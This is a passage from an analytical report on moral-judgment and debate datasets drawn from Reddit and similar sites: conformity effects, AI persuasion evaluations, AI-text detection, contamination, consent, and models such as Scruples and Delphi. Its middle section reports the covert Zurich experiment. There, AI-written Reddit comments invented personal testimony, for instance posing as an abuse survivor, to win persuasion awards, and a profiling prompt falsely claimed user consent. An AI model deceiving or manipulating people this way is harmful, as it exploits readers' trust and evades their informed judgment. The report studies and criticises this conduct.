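Better voting rules could help. On DebateArt, a similar site that *Debatrix* (2024) uses as a source, voters must explain their decisions in detail and experienced moderators check the votes. A voter who only wants to support an ally has to invent a justification. The drawback is less data, since the *Debatrix* test set contains only 100 DebateArt debates.

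### Verdicts on r/AmItheAsshole

A verdict on r/AmItheAsshole records whom a commenter blames after reading one side's story, and often after reading other people's verdicts.

*Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested how much other people's verdicts affect people's moral judgments. The researchers preregistered the experiment, filing their plan before collecting data. They recruited 2,159 adults online and gave each two dilemmas from a pool of 135 real posts. In one post, for example, the writer was a millionaire and had not told their partner.

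Participants first gave a verdict and said how confident they were. Some then saw what share of Reddit commenters agreed and disagreed with them, pictured as 100 coloured figures. Others saw how certain each side had sounded, and others saw both. A control group did an unrelated task about the post's topic. Everyone then judged the dilemma again without having seen any new arguments.

A judgment counted as "weakened" if the person changed their verdict or became less confident. This happened to 5.3% of judgments in the control group, 15.9% among people who saw only how divided the community was, 10.6% among those who saw only certainty, and 12.1% among those who saw both. Among those who saw only the division, judgments weakened 27.3% of the time for people in the minority and 7.9% for people in the majority.

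The displays also made some people more confident. Among participants who weren't already at maximum confidence, 25.9% of those shown only the division became more confident, compared with 8.6% of the control group. People in the majority were more likely to gain confidence than those in the minority. A visible split can therefore entrench the leading verdict even when few people switch sides.

This is why verdicts cast in view of others are not independent samples of opinion. If 100 people judge a story in separate rooms, each answer adds new information about what people think. If the thirtieth person has read 29 verdicts, part of their answer repeats information that is already in the count. Statisticians can express the loss as an effective sample size:

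effective number of verdicts = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Mutual influence among commenters creates a correlation, r, between any two verdicts. If r is just 0.1, 100 verdicts provide only about as much information as nine independent ones. Nobody has measured r for r/AmItheAsshole, so this example only illustrates how quickly information is lost as correlation rises. A researcher who treats all 100 verdicts as independent will be far too confident about what the wider community believes. Chen and colleagues chose to count comments instead of Reddit's upvotes, partly because upvotes accumulate on the leading verdict.

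By contrast, in the observational study *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations*, Goglia, Vega and Gandelli (2025) compared comments before and after the majority verdict appeared in over 6,000 r/AmItheAsshole threads. Disagreement increased after the verdict appeared. Later commenters kept to the same side, favourable or unfavourable to the poster, but diverged from the exact verdict.

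The two results are compatible. Chen and colleagues questioned the same people twice and assigned the displays at random, whereas Goglia and colleagues compared whole discussions, in which different people may comment early and late. Someone who agrees with a published verdict may see no reason to repeat it. Early commenters can also read one another's comments, so the "before" period isn't free of influence. If some people react against the majority, their verdicts still depend on it.

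The experiment is also limited because the team deliberately chose divisive posts, 105 of which had a minority of at least 30%, and measured only immediate reactions to a short summary. It can't show whether people were right to reconsider. Learning that most people disagree may be a good reason to think again, or it may lead someone to abandon a correct judgment. To collect independent verdicts, a site would need to hide all comments and votes until the user has answered.

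| Signal | What it records | What else moves it | What better evidence of soundness would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact vote | a claim's weight in a line of argument | probably position and earlier votes | voters' own stances, and a separate question about truth |
| Delta | one poster's report of a changed view | timing, length, style | similar timing and length, and the poster's reasons |
| debate.org win | points or conversions among a few voters | prior belief, allegiance | voters of mixed views who must explain their votes |
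| r/AmItheAsshole verdict | whom a commenter blames | other people's verdicts, a one-sided story | private verdicts, and both sides of the story |

### When judgments track the truth

Debate can help audiences judge claims more accurately, though how much it helps depends on what they already believed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people assessed factual claims about COVID-19 after hearing either two AI debaters on opposite sides or a single AI adviser. Those who heard a debate were more accurate, with an improvement of 15.2% for people with mainstream prior beliefs and 4.7% for sceptics.

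This result is encouraging for Kialo and debate.org, which also show both sides. But the researchers could measure the benefit only because the claims had known answers. They could not have scored judgments about the morality of abortion this way.

### OpenAI's r/ChangeMyView test

OpenAI has used r/ChangeMyView to check whether its models were becoming dangerously persuasive. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* (2025), a safety document that the company published with its o3-mini model that January, sets out the procedure:

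1. OpenAI collected existing posts from the forum.
2. It collected persuasive replies by human users as a baseline.
3. It prompted its models to write replies that would change the poster's mind.
4. Human raters read a post with either a human or an AI reply, and graded the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5 using a rubric.
5. OpenAI gathered 3,000 of these ratings and compared the scores.

OpenAI ran all this away from the forum, unlike the University of Zurich researchers who covertly posted AI-written replies there.

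The result is a percentile, which OpenAI defines as the probability that a random reply from the model gets a higher rating than a random human reply. Suppose three human replies score 2, 3 and 4, and three AI replies score 4, 4 and 5. The AI reply wins seven of the nine possible pairs and ties two, which puts the model at the 78th percentile, or the 89th if each tie counts as half a win. OpenAI doesn't explain how it counted ties, which must be common on a five-point scale.

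o3-mini scored between the 80th and 90th percentiles, as did the older models GPT-4o and o1. OpenAI judged this to be human-level persuasion and rated the risk "medium". Clearly superhuman performance would have meant a score well above the 95th percentile.

The models' scores were not based on deltas. The raters were third parties who may never have held the poster's view, so they were estimating how persuasive a reply would be. They could easily have rewarded fluency or length, and OpenAI doesn't mention matching the replies for either. The baseline was also Reddit users, so a score at the 85th percentile is weak evidence of how a model compares with a trained advocate.

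OpenAI seems to have dropped the test soon afterwards. Four weeks later, its *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) listed only two persuasion tests, both games in which one model tries to get another to pay money or say a secret word. The company wrote that it was reconsidering its approach because real influence also depends on how people personalise content, spread it widely and repeat it over time.

### AI against expert persuaders

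A much larger study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), measured changes in people's attitudes. It included four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again.

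AI beat ordinary people by 8.2 points and the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6. It beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had helped choose the topics, had prepared in advance and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. It also beat professional charity canvassers by 5.9 points. In the fourth experiment, where people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, AI raised almost 15 pence more per person than the canvassers.

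The researchers then looked for the source of the AI's advantage. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When they slowed the AI and limited it to short messages, it only tied with debaters who had spent about eight hours training against it. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of checkable factual claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

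The number of claims probably isn't the whole explanation. The slowed AI still made about 12 claims per conversation. The trained debaters were just as persuasive with fewer than five, judging by the reported increase from training. The experiment also changed speed and length together, so it can't separate their effects. But the AI did lose about four points of persuasive effect when it had to write less and more slowly.

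Most of the effect had faded when the team contacted participants again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero.

### Why persuasion is a poor proxy for moral quality

Comparing the slowed AI with the fast version tests whether better positions persuade more. Both argued for the same proposals, so their merits were the same, but the slowed AI persuaded people less. A researcher who scored the proposals by persuasion would have rated them higher when the faster version defended them.

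More information can be a good reason to change one's mind, and someone who has heard 37 relevant facts is often in a better position to judge than someone who has heard 12. But this does little to justify the persuasion in these conversations, because people mostly couldn't filter out the false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and that people were hardly more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of its claims were false. Each persuader also gave only one side.

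More persuasive arguments can be rated lower in quality. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) found that models are more persuasive when they defend positions that match their prior beliefs, but that a judge model rated their arguments for the opposite positions as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Because the judge was a language model, its ratings aren't a reliable measure of quality either, but the result shows that neither measure can replace the other.

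The problem is harder for moral questions because many moral arguments depend on a premise that fact-checking can't settle, such as "it is wrong to harm a defenceless person". In a conversation about policy, a researcher can check the facts and discount a persuader who got them wrong. If a thousand people change their minds after hearing a moral argument, a researcher can't tell from the count alone whether they recognised a good reason or responded to the message's length, timing or confidence.

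## Are the debates still human-written, unseen by models and lawful to use?

OpenAI ran its persuasion test on a copy of r/ChangeMyView. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich ran one on the live forum without telling anyone there. Their AI-written comments won deltas, so anyone who downloads deltas from those months may mistake a language model's successes for people's.

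Better labelling can't fix three possible problems with debate data. Some of the text may be written by AI but presented as human, a model may have read the test material during training, and the people who collected the material may have had no right to use it.

### The Zurich experiment

The researchers described their method in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* They left out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and assigned the others at random to one of three kinds of AI reply. For each post, the system drafted 16 replies and a language model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winner for harmful content, and an account posted it, typically after about 15 minutes.

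| Reply | What the model had to work with | Replies that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | the post | 17% | 12–23% |
| Personalised | the post, plus the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% | 13–25% |
| Community-aligned | the post, after fine-tuning on comments that had earned deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | not applicable | 3% | 2–3% |

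For the personalised replies, another model inferred the poster's details from their last 100 posts and comments. Personalisation made almost no difference to the result. Fine-tuning on successful comments seems to have worsened it, but the fine-tuned condition used only GPT-4o while the other two drew on three different models, so the choice of model may explain some of the difference.

The draft probably overstates the large gap in persuasiveness between AI and humans. The team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because it discarded posts that were later deleted. If posters who kept their view were more likely to delete, the surviving posts would make the AI look more persuasive than it was. The researchers also didn't assign posts at random to humans or AI. Their baseline was every human comment made directly on a post, including the many that posters never read. They did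 report that the results held after they controlled for how quickly a comment appeared, which was one of the AI's advantages.

The AI also had the advantage of being able to invent personal experiences. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports more than 1,700 AI comments and quotes accounts posing as a male survivor of statutory rape, a worker at a domestic violence shelter and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Readers reasonably give weight to first-hand testimony in a moral argument, so a delta for such a comment may reflect trust in an experience that never happened. The draft doesn't separate these comments from the rest.

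The forum's moderators told users about the experiment in April 2025 (CMV Mod Team, 2025, *META*). They objected that the forum bans undisclosed AI text and that nobody had agreed to be profiled, and said they would have refused permission. They also said that the university's ethics commission had authorised arguments based on values, and that the researchers had switched to personalised ones without consulting it again.

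The researchers replied that people come to r/ChangeMyView to hear arguments against their views, that disclosure would have made the study impossible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. The commission gave the principal investigator a formal warning but told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that blocking publication would be disproportionate.

Parts of this defence are unconvincing. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the prompt for the profiling model falsely stated that users had given informed consent. It also reports that the ethics committee had given the team non-binding advice to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The importance of the question is a weaker excuse because OpenAI had studied something similar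 without deceiving anyone, although an offline test can't show how real posters would respond.

Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. The researchers then apologised, decided not to publish, and said they had permanently stopped using the dataset, as Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports.

The draft treats the lack of complaints during the experiment as a sign that users couldn't tell AI comments from human ones. But the forum's Rule 3 seems to discourage users from accusing others of posting AI comments, since the moderators had to explain that discussing the fake accounts under the announcement wouldn't break it. Reddit's own systems did detect some of the activity, and according to Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded*, the company removed 21 of the 34 accounts.

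Those removals make it harder to clean the data. The moderators' announcement lists only the 13 accounts that were still active, so a researcher who uses it to filter an old download would miss the other 21. The researchers counted 137 deltas altogether, according to a 404 Media report that Administrata reposted. That number is negligible in a corpus of the whole forum, but it could matter in a small test set built from recent winning replies.

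### How much of the text is AI-written?

Any corpus that ends before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is almost entirely free of AI-written text. These include the standard r/ChangeMyView, debate.org, Kialo and IBM collections. For newer text, researchers use detectors to estimate how much is AI-written, and the estimates vary with the forum, the year and the length of the text.

*Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) provides the best evidence on debate forums. The researchers ran a free detector, Fast-DetectGPT, on nine million long comments from 51 Reddit communities between 2022 and 2024. A group of five discussion forums that included r/ChangeMyView had the least AI text, and no forum in the group exceeded 1.28% in any month. The highest figure in any community was 8.46%, on r/teenagers. Comments counted as AI-written only if the detector gave a probability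 of at least 99%, and lowering the threshold to 95% doubled the overall estimate.

The r/teenagers figure also shows how a detector can go wrong. It flagged comments posted there before ChatGPT existed, which were repetitive and had little punctuation. La Cava and colleagues suggest that older text generators wrote them, but it seems at least as likely that teenagers did.

Advice forums have probably changed more, though mainly in their posts. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 forums for practical advice with 90 hobby forums, before ChatGPT and again in 2024–25. The share of AI-written posts rose 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice forums than in the hobby forums, but the share of AI-written comments did not. These comparisons exclude any increase common to both groups, so the total increase could be much higher.

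More recent figures are higher. *r/ADHD* (2026), a study of an advice and support forum, ran the commercial detector Pangram on 100 random posts from each year. Pangram flagged none from 2020 to 2023, 6% in 2024 and 21% in 2025, including posts it judged only partly AI-written. With 100 posts, the 2025 figure could plausibly be from 14% to 30%.

Pangram has also published data from users of its browser extension who agreed to share their results. Between April and June 2026, it classed 3% of Reddit items of 50 to 250 words and 13% of longer ones as fully AI-written, according to The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*. It classed 98% of replies as human-written. In 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, the chief executive of Pangram, which sells the detector, said the true rates are probably higher because people who install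 a detector tend to avoid AI text.

The only figure for r/AmItheAsshole itself seems to come from a pseudonymous blog. Datomancer's *how much of reddit is just ai slop* (2025) estimates that 23% of posts are potentially AI-written. This is weak evidence, but a figure above 10% would fit the results for long posts elsewhere.

### What the detectors miss

A detector's count includes mistakes in both directions:

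flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate

False alarms matter most when AI text is rare. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) used a detector that wrongly flagged 1.7% of human Reddit text. La Cava and colleagues cite the paper's overall estimate of AI text on Reddit as about 2.5%. At those rates, more than half of the flagged text could be human-written.

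Commercial detectors can usually tell human writing from model writing, at least in tidy prose. Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on 495 passages by established writers. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the passages as machine-written, and Originality.ai flagged 19. All three caught nearly all the text that a model wrote from a plain prompt, but they missed between 10% and 18% when the model had five samples of an author's work to imitate. Forum comments are usually shorter and messier, although Pangram and GPTZero also made no mistakes on the 50 human Reddit posts in a test for *Synthetic Sources?* (2026).

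Text that a person drafts and a chatbot polishes is harder to detect than text written entirely by a chatbot, and it may be the most common kind of AI text on these forums. *ARB* (2026) tested the two free detectors that Ibrahim and Zaki used. Fast-DetectGPT caught 91% of text that a model had written from scratch but only 31% of human text that a model had rewritten. Binoculars caught 94% and 15%, respectively. If 10% of posts were human drafts polished by AI, the ones Fast-DetectGPT flagged would make up only about 3% of all posts.

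Deleting all the text a detector flags can also remove some people's writing more often than others'. In *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), an old detector flagged 1.9% of posts by Reddit users who were probably autistic and 1.5% of other Reddit posts. The difference is small, and newer detectors may not share it, but a team that filters a moral corpus should check whose arguments it is removing.

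AI text does more damage in the verdicts than in the stories. If AI invents a quarrel on r/AmItheAsshole and 200 people judge it, their verdicts are still human moral judgments, though the story no longer shows what people really quarrel about. If AI writes the verdicts, the labels are not evidence of what people think. The estimates suggest that most of the AI text is in the stories. But one AI comment can decide a post's official verdict if it gets the most votes. In ten months of data from r/relationship_advice, La Cava and colleagues found that AI comments scored significantly higher than human ones.

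### Could the model have seen the answer?

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test material, so a good score may reflect memory. Reddit threads are especially vulnerable because the question and answer appear on the same page. A thread on r/AmItheAsshole, for example, contains the story, the commenters' tags and the final verdict. Other websites also retell popular stories.

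A model tested on r/ChangeMyView may have been trained on the winning reply. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* points out that OpenAI has an agreement to train on Reddit content and has tested its models on posts from the forum. A model that reproduces an argument that once won a delta may be mistaken for a skilled persuader.

If every remembered verdict is correct, then

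measured accuracy = share remembered + (1 − share remembered) × accuracy on the rest

If a model has memorised the verdicts on 40% of the test stories and gets 65% of the others right, it will score 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.65 = 79%. On new stories it would score 65%, which is worse than always answering "not the asshole", since that answer would have been right for 78% of the stories that Betti and colleagues analysed.

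A model can also do well because it was trained on thousands of other threads and learned how the community tends to judge. This skill carries over to new stories, so it isn't strictly contamination, but it isn't reasoning about the case either.

A model trained on a thread won't necessarily repeat the thread's verdict. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) includes four r/AmItheAsshole posts chosen because the top comment blamed the poster and GPT-4o did not, so they don't show how often the two disagree. Later training that makes a chatbot more agreeable might override a verdict it could otherwise recall.

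The most straightforward of researchers' three main defences against contamination is to use posts written after the model's training data ends, as some newer tests do. This works for the original model, but developers often keep training models on later material, and a model with web access can look up the thread. Each new release also requires a test with newer posts. Recent posts are more likely to be AI-written, while a post from 2015 is almost certainly human but may well be in the training data.

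Another defence is to paraphrase the story. This stops a model from matching exact sentences, but a model that has memorised the thread about the secret millionaire, for example, could still identify it from the plot. Changing the facts would hide the plot better, but commenters judged the original facts, so their verdict may no longer apply. If researchers use a language model to rewrite the story, they also turn human text into AI text and may remove the self-pity or contempt that commenters reacted to.

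The remaining defence is to remove items that the model recognises. A researcher can show it the first half of a post and see whether it continues word for word, or give it only the title and ask for the verdict. A model that can't continue the post word for word may still have learned the verdict, and a correct verdict from the title alone may be a lucky guess. A model that always answers "not the asshole" would be right for 78% of titles, and removing all of those stories would leave only the ones in which the community blamed the poster. Famous stories are also more likely to be removed, and each model would be tested on a different set of stories.

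The defences are more informative together. If a model scores 80% on the original stories and 65% on careful paraphrases, it was probably relying on memory. If it scores 80% on both, it may be reasoning well, or it may have recognised the plots.

### Who may collect and use the posts

Until 2023, researchers could get almost all of Reddit from Pushshift, a free archive. That year Reddit cut off Pushshift's general access and began charging heavy users of its API, the interface through which programs download posts. Small, non-commercial projects could still use the API for free, but it returns only about the latest thousand items in any listing, too few to reconstruct ten years of a forum. Reddit's terms also forbid training models on its users' posts without permission. Many academics now rely on unofficial copies. Ibrahim and Zaki, for example, used Arctic Shift, a successor to Pushshift.

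AI companies can pay to use Reddit posts. Reddit signed a licensing deal with Google in February 2024 and one with OpenAI that May. It has also sued companies it accuses of taking posts without paying. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic, alleging that the company kept scraping the site after saying it had stopped. That October it sued the AI search company Perplexity and three data-scraping firms, alleging that they collected Reddit text through Google's search results.

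Reddit's users keep the copyright in what they write and give Reddit a broad licence to use it. The lawsuits are therefore about Reddit's control of access to the posts. If Reddit wins, companies will have a stronger reason to buy licences, but users will have no more say than before in how their posts are used.

The rules also depend on who is copying and where. European Union copyright law lets research organisations copy material for text and data mining if they have lawful access to it. Commercial developers have a similar right unless the copyright holder opts out. Neither rule settles whether a university may publish its copy for a company to train on.

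Anyone can read Kialo's debates, but a corpus copies and redistributes them, and training a commercial model on it goes beyond that. Kialo and its users may not have agreed to either use, even though several Kialo corpora have been published. A team starting now should get Kialo's written permission for its particular purpose.

debate.org has closed, so researchers depend on the copy that Durmus and Cardie released. Users of the old site can no longer log in to correct or delete anything. Their arguments remain in the corpus, and so do the religion, income and views on abortion that some of them listed on their profiles.

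### Did the authors agree?

The case for studying public posts is that people chose to publish them, mostly under pseudonyms, where anyone could read them. Asking 100,000 people for consent is impractical, and those who answered would be unrepresentative. Most studies report only totals, which expose nobody. Strict limits would also mainly affect academics, since the platforms and the companies that buy licences would still have the data. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) condemns the Zurich study partly because, it argues, companies use such scandals as an excuse to restrict research in the public interest while running experiments on their own users.

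The case against using these posts is that people who posted on a forum in 2014 expected readers, and perhaps a journalist, but hardly any expected to be training a commercial chatbot. Accepting a website's terms is weak evidence that they agreed to a use that didn't exist yet. The people described in r/AmItheAsshole posts, such as a sister or flatmate, never agreed to anything. Deleting a post doesn't remove it from archives that already hold a copy or from models already trained on it. Formal oversight is also patchy. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 review in which only 13.9% of Reddit studies mentioned an ethics board or something similar.

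These arguments apply differently to research and to training. Counting how often commenters blame men poses little risk to any author, and researchers can reduce that risk further. Ibrahim and Zaki collected no usernames and kept no text after scoring it, partly because their sample included forums for grieving people and abuse survivors. The fact that the posts were public is a weaker justification for training a commercial model, because the developer profits from the text, may reproduce parts of it, and can't easily remove it from the model.

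The r/ChangeMyView moderators distinguish between observing people and manipulating them. One told Retraction Watch that they are happy to give data and help to researchers, especially those who ask first. Moderators can't consent on behalf of every user, but they know what their community would object to, and asking them takes little effort.

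## What do models learn from training on debate data?

In 2020, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington made two training sets from r/AmItheAsshole. One team paid crowdworkers to write moral rules about the posts and discarded the community's verdicts, while the other tried to predict those verdicts. A year later, an overlapping group used material from both projects to train Delphi, a model that judges any situation a user types in. Critics questioned whether anyone should train a model to do that.

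### Rules of thumb

For *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), Forbes, Hwang and colleagues collected 104,000 one-sentence situations, about 30,000 of which were titles of r/AmItheAsshole posts. For each situation, crowdworkers wrote one to five rules of the kind one might teach a five-year-old. When someone punches a friend who stole from them, for example, the rules include "It is unacceptable to injure a person" and "It is OK to want to take revenge". Workers also labelled the 292,000 rules with attributes such as the moral foundation involved and how many people would agree.

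The models learned to write a rule for a given situation. People then rated each rule's relevance from 1 to 3. Rules by T5, a Google language model, averaged 2.78, and rules by OpenAI's GPT-2 XL averaged 2.53. Rules picked at random averaged 1.25.

The team also trained GPT-2 XL on this dataset without pretraining, and its rules averaged only 1.37. The models' ability to match a rule to a situation therefore seems to depend mostly on pretraining, while the dataset taught them to express the match as a rule. But a large model without pretraining will struggle to learn English from so little text, so the low score may reflect poor English more than poor moral judgment.

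Fine-tuning worked poorly for some of the labels. When the researchers specified how widely people should agree with a rule, GPT-2 XL scored 0.38 out of 1 for meeting the request, while random rules scored 0.41. The labels may be the cause, since a model can't learn a pattern that the labellers don't share. Most rules had only one labeller each. When Galarnyk and colleagues checked the 400 rules that had 50 labellers each, Krippendorff's alpha for the question of how widely people would agree was −0.032, slightly worse than chance.

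Forbes and colleagues then had GPT-2 XL write rules for 50,000 political headlines. They report that the results strongly support earlier findings that liberals stress fairness and care while conservatives stress loyalty and purity. The correlations are in that direction, but the one for fairness is only 0.05, which accounts for about 0.25% of the variation.

### Predicting a divided verdict

*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) keeps the community's 626,714 judgments on 32,766 stories from r/AmItheAsshole. A model trained on this data reads a story and its title, then predicts how the judgments split among all five verdicts, including INFO. Posters often edit their stories after reading the comments, and these edits could reveal the verdict, so the dataset uses the original text saved by a bot.

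Half the stories have eight judgments or fewer, so the recorded majority depends partly on who happened to comment. Suppose 60% of the community would blame the story's author. Among eight random commenters, a majority would blame the author 59% of the time, a majority would clear the author 17% of the time, and the rest of the time they would tie. Even a model that correctly predicted the community's majority opinion would therefore often get the recorded verdict wrong.

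Lourie and colleagues therefore estimated the best score that any model could achieve. They imagined a perfect predictor that knows the true split for each story but not which people will comment, and assumed that

judgments on a story ~ Multinomial(true split, number of judgments)

true split ~ Dirichlet(α)

The first line treats each judgment as an independent draw from the community. The second describes how often stories are one-sided or divisive, and the team fitted α to the whole dataset. Together they give a range of plausible true splits for each story, and the estimated ceiling is the perfect predictor's average score over that range. In simulations, the estimate was within about 3% of the true value.

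The researchers also made an easier test. They took 10,000 pairs of actions from the titles and asked crowdworkers which action in each pair was less ethical. In one pair, all five workers judged telling a mother and grandmother to keep a toddler quiet in a library to be less ethical than putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. The table gives F1 scores, averaged across the possible answers.

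| Predictor | Stories, five verdicts | Pairs of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the text | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Best word-count method | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| RoBERTa, a successor to BERT | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| Human | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.71 | 0.85 |

Lourie and colleagues suggest that models can learn basic ethical judgments but have trouble following complicated stories. This may be right, but the tests also differ in the number of possible answers and in who gave them. Single words also account for much of the models' success on pairs. In the training pairs, actions with the main verb "ruining" were the less ethical choice 92 times out of 110, which makes sense. Actions with "ordering" were the more ethical choice 31 times out of 34, and a model will learn this pattern too, although it is probably an accident of a few posts.

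The estimated ceiling for stories is probably too high, because commenters' judgments are not independent. If early comments sway later ones, a divisive story can look one-sided, and the method will classify it as easy to predict. The simulations didn't include this effect.

*Scruples* also introduced a new last layer for the model. When an ordinary classifier gives a 50% chance of blame, that could reflect either uncertainty about what the community thinks or a confident prediction that the community is evenly split. The new layer distinguishes the two by predicting a range of possible splits. A model that can report disagreement is more useful than one that always picks a side, though the new layer reduced RoBERTa's prediction error on stories only slightly, from 1.046 to 1.030. A perfect predictor would score about 0.742.

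### Delphi

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) went back to single answers with Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million judgments, including the rules from Social Chemistry and the paired actions from Scruples. A user types a short description and Delphi returns a short judgment. Its answers are that killing a bear is wrong, killing a bear to save a child is okay, and killing a bear to please a child is wrong.

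Delphi gave the correct judgment on 92.8% of examples held back from the collection it was trained on, compared with 60.2% for OpenAI's GPT-3. Jiang and colleagues conclude that models need explicit moral teaching. But Delphi had trained on over a million examples of how crowdworkers phrase and judge such items, while GPT-3 had only a prompt. Delphi also started from a different model, UNICORN, which specialised in answering commonsense questions. Some of the gap is surely due to moral content, but the comparison can't show how much.

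Delphi's public demo received more than four million queries. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors found it fairly easy to get racist, sexist and even pro-genocidal answers. In other answers, spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children was okay, but spending $15 billion was wasteful. A disclaimer soon appeared on the website, followed by terms that visitors had to accept before asking anything.

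### Does predicting moral opinion create moral authority?

Jiang and colleagues call Delphi descriptive because it predicts what people would say about an action. In the main critique, *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) accept that a collection of judgments can describe opinion, but argue that answering a user with "it's wrong" is telling them what not to do, even if the model's creators call it descriptive.

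Talat and colleagues also object to averaging moral opinions, because they deny that moral questions have the kind of answer that makes averaging work. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported that the average of many guesses at an ox's weight came very close to the true figure. This works because the ox has a weight and people's errors tend to cancel out. Talat and colleagues point out that an average of opinions usually reproduces the majority view. In parts of Europe, a model trained this way could learn that discrimination against Roma people is acceptable.

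They also argue that moral views improve through open disagreement, as views on slavery did, and that nobody can debate with Delphi. The crowdworkers who supplied the judgments never saw the user's question, don't know how the model combines their answers, and can't be asked for their reasons. Delphi's answers seem to express public opinion, but no person or organisation takes responsibility for them.

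Some of Delphi's judgments aren't moral. Its answer that drinking soy milk is "bad" if you are allergic to soy is medical advice, and its answer that Mormons shouldn't drink coffee is a religious rule.

In a later version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues reply that AI systems already make decisions with moral consequences, such as screening job applicants, too fast and on too large a scale for regulation and human supervision to catch every mistake. They see Delphi as an imperfect improvement on systems with no moral sense, and show that it can help other software detect hate speech. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) adds that millions of people now use chatbots as decision aids.

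Jiang and colleagues also appeal to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed building ethics up from people's moral judgments and later added principles of justice that can overrule widely held beliefs. They present Delphi as the bottom-up part of this process and agree that it also needs such principles.

The practical part of this reply is convincing for a filter that flags abusive text for a person to check, but it does less to justify a public website that gives verdicts on any situation. The appeal to Rawls is weaker, because his 1951 proposal relied on the considered judgments of competent people, while Delphi relied on whoever took the task. Delphi also had no step in which a principle could correct a popular mistake.

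Talat and colleagues go too far if they mean that every prediction of moral opinion is a moral instruction. "About 70% of American crowdworkers would call this wrong" is a claim about crowdworkers, and a user can accept it and still disagree with them. Delphi's short answers didn't give the percentage or mention the crowdworkers. Much of the trouble therefore came from the choice of output format, since *Scruples* had already shown how to predict the percentage.

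### Arguments aimed at moral foundations

Other researchers have trained models on the arguments themselves. In *The Moral Debater*, Alshomary and colleagues wanted a system that takes a topic, a side and a set of moral foundations and produces an argument that appeals to those foundations. They trained only one part of it, a BERT classifier that labels a sentence with the foundation it appeals to.

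The training data was 230,000 short argumentative texts from Reddit, labelled automatically. Software had already marked the aspects each text mentions, and the team used a lexicon to convert those aspects into moral foundations, so a text about obedience would get the label "authority". When two of the researchers checked 100 labels, only 44 were accepted by both, and 77 by at least one.

The resulting classifier was weak. Its average F1 on 220 human-labelled arguments was 0.40, compared with 0.28 for a similar model trained on tweets and 0.18 for a simple word list. When it detected an appeal to loyalty, it was right only 21% of the time. It may also have learned to recognise topics instead of moral appeals, since 54% of the labels for marijuana legalisation were "authority".

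To write an argument, the system searched 400 million news articles for sentences on the topic, removed those with unwanted moral foundations, and passed the rest to Project Debater, IBM's debating software. It wrote three versions for each side of ten topics. One version targeted care and fairness, which liberals tend to stress, another targeted loyalty, authority and purity, which matter more to conservatives, and the third targeted no particular foundation.

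The researchers then read all 60 arguments and marked the foundations they found. The filter had some effect for care and fairness, which made up 53% of the appeals in the version aimed at them and 32% in the version with no target. It did not increase the share of appeals to loyalty, authority and purity, which was 66% in the version aimed at them and 68% in the version with no target.

In the audience study, three liberals and three conservatives ranked the versions by effectiveness. The care-and-fairness version did best, with an average rank of 1.72, compared with 2.08 for the version with no target and 2.20 for the "conservative" version. Conservatives preferred the care-and-fairness version even more strongly than liberals did. This doesn't show that conservatives care less about loyalty and authority than about fairness, because the "conservative" arguments contained no more loyalty,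 authority and purity, taken together, than ordinary ones. The six readers may simply have found the care-and-fairness texts better written.

### Rewards from Kialo votes

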